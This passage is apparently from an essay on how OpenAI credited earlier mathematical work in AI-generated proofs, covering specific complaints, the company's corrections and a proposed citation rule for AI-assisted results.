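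The second complaint was about group theory. One of the ten results is that there is a group that is not sofic, which roughly means that finite groups of permutations can't approximate it well. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned at first, then read the proof as he would a human's and found that its key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas correctly in the paper, but he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI had announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", even though the two earlier papers were progress.

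The headline about misconduct therefore fits Miller's accusation but not Fournier-Facio's. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper and had as much reason as anyone to feel slighted, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

OpenAI changed the sentence about the decade, and its announcement now calls the problems "long-standing". A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week. A human author would also correct a paper after a complaint, but would usually write back as well. Miller had to look for other ways to reach OpenAI because the paper gave no contact address, and had still received no reply by 16 August.

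OpenAI has since made some changes. On 21 September, it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it was working with an independent group on how to review and communicate AI results. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the large October release, says that OpenAI consulted this group, based at the Institute for Advanced Study, and put the papers in a public repository with procedures for revisions and citations. It also commits OpenAI to better citations in future releases, which suggests that the citations in the October release could be better.

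### What a workable rule would require

For each step that a paper presents as new, whoever publishes it should cite the closest earlier argument that a competent search would find, whether or not the model used it. A rule based on which papers influenced the model won't work, because usually nobody knows. "Similar to an argument of Ellenberg and Venkatesh" is accurate, while "following Ellenberg and Venkatesh" would be a guess about where the model's argument came from.

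Limiting the duty to cite similar earlier work to the steps a paper claims as new mostly answers the objection that bibliographies would grow without limit because every argument resembles something. In the unit distance manuscript, the duty would clearly cover the pigeonhole step. Lenstra's codes are a more marginal case, since OpenAI already credits other people for the towers, but a sentence on the codes would be useful to readers.

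Simple searches would catch only some omissions. The Mellin transform paper was easy to find because the same technical terms appear in both the paper and the proof. Ellenberg and Venkatesh were studying class groups, not distances in the plane, so it probably took number theorists to notice the similarity. OpenAI had recruited several to check the proof. It could have asked them for missing sources and waited to publish until it had added those sources. This would have been easy, since it released their paper and its own on the same day.

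The company should do most of the work when it chooses the problem, runs the model and publishes the result. Only the company can search the full chain of thought for names and titles, and it could publish the relevant passages without releasing everything. It can also have its models search the literature, as GPT-5 did successfully for the Erdős problems in 2025. A person would still have to read the sources they suggest, because a model can misdescribe a source or invent one. The same person should approve the press release, since the claim Fournier-Facio objected to was in the announcement and not in the paper.

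Relying on readers to report omissions works for one paper but not for hundreds. It also puts the burden on the people whose ideas went uncredited, who have to find the paper, read it and persuade the company to answer. A company should at least offer them a named contact and a public log of corrections. Once someone has pointed out a missing source, the publisher knows about it, so it no longer matters much whether the model had access to it.

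Journals can enforce some standards for crediting earlier work through rules like the *Annals* policy on citations, but they have no power over a manuscript on a company's website. The advisory group can only make recommendations. The remaining pressure on OpenAI is its reputation among mathematicians, which it evidently cares about, since it changed its announcement within days.

The rule has to be less demanding for a mathematician who gets an idea from ChatGPT, because they can't see the training data and may not have a panel of experts to ask. But they can search for the idea by its technical terms, ask a colleague in the relevant field, and state in the AI-use declaration that the idea came from the model and that they found no earlier source.
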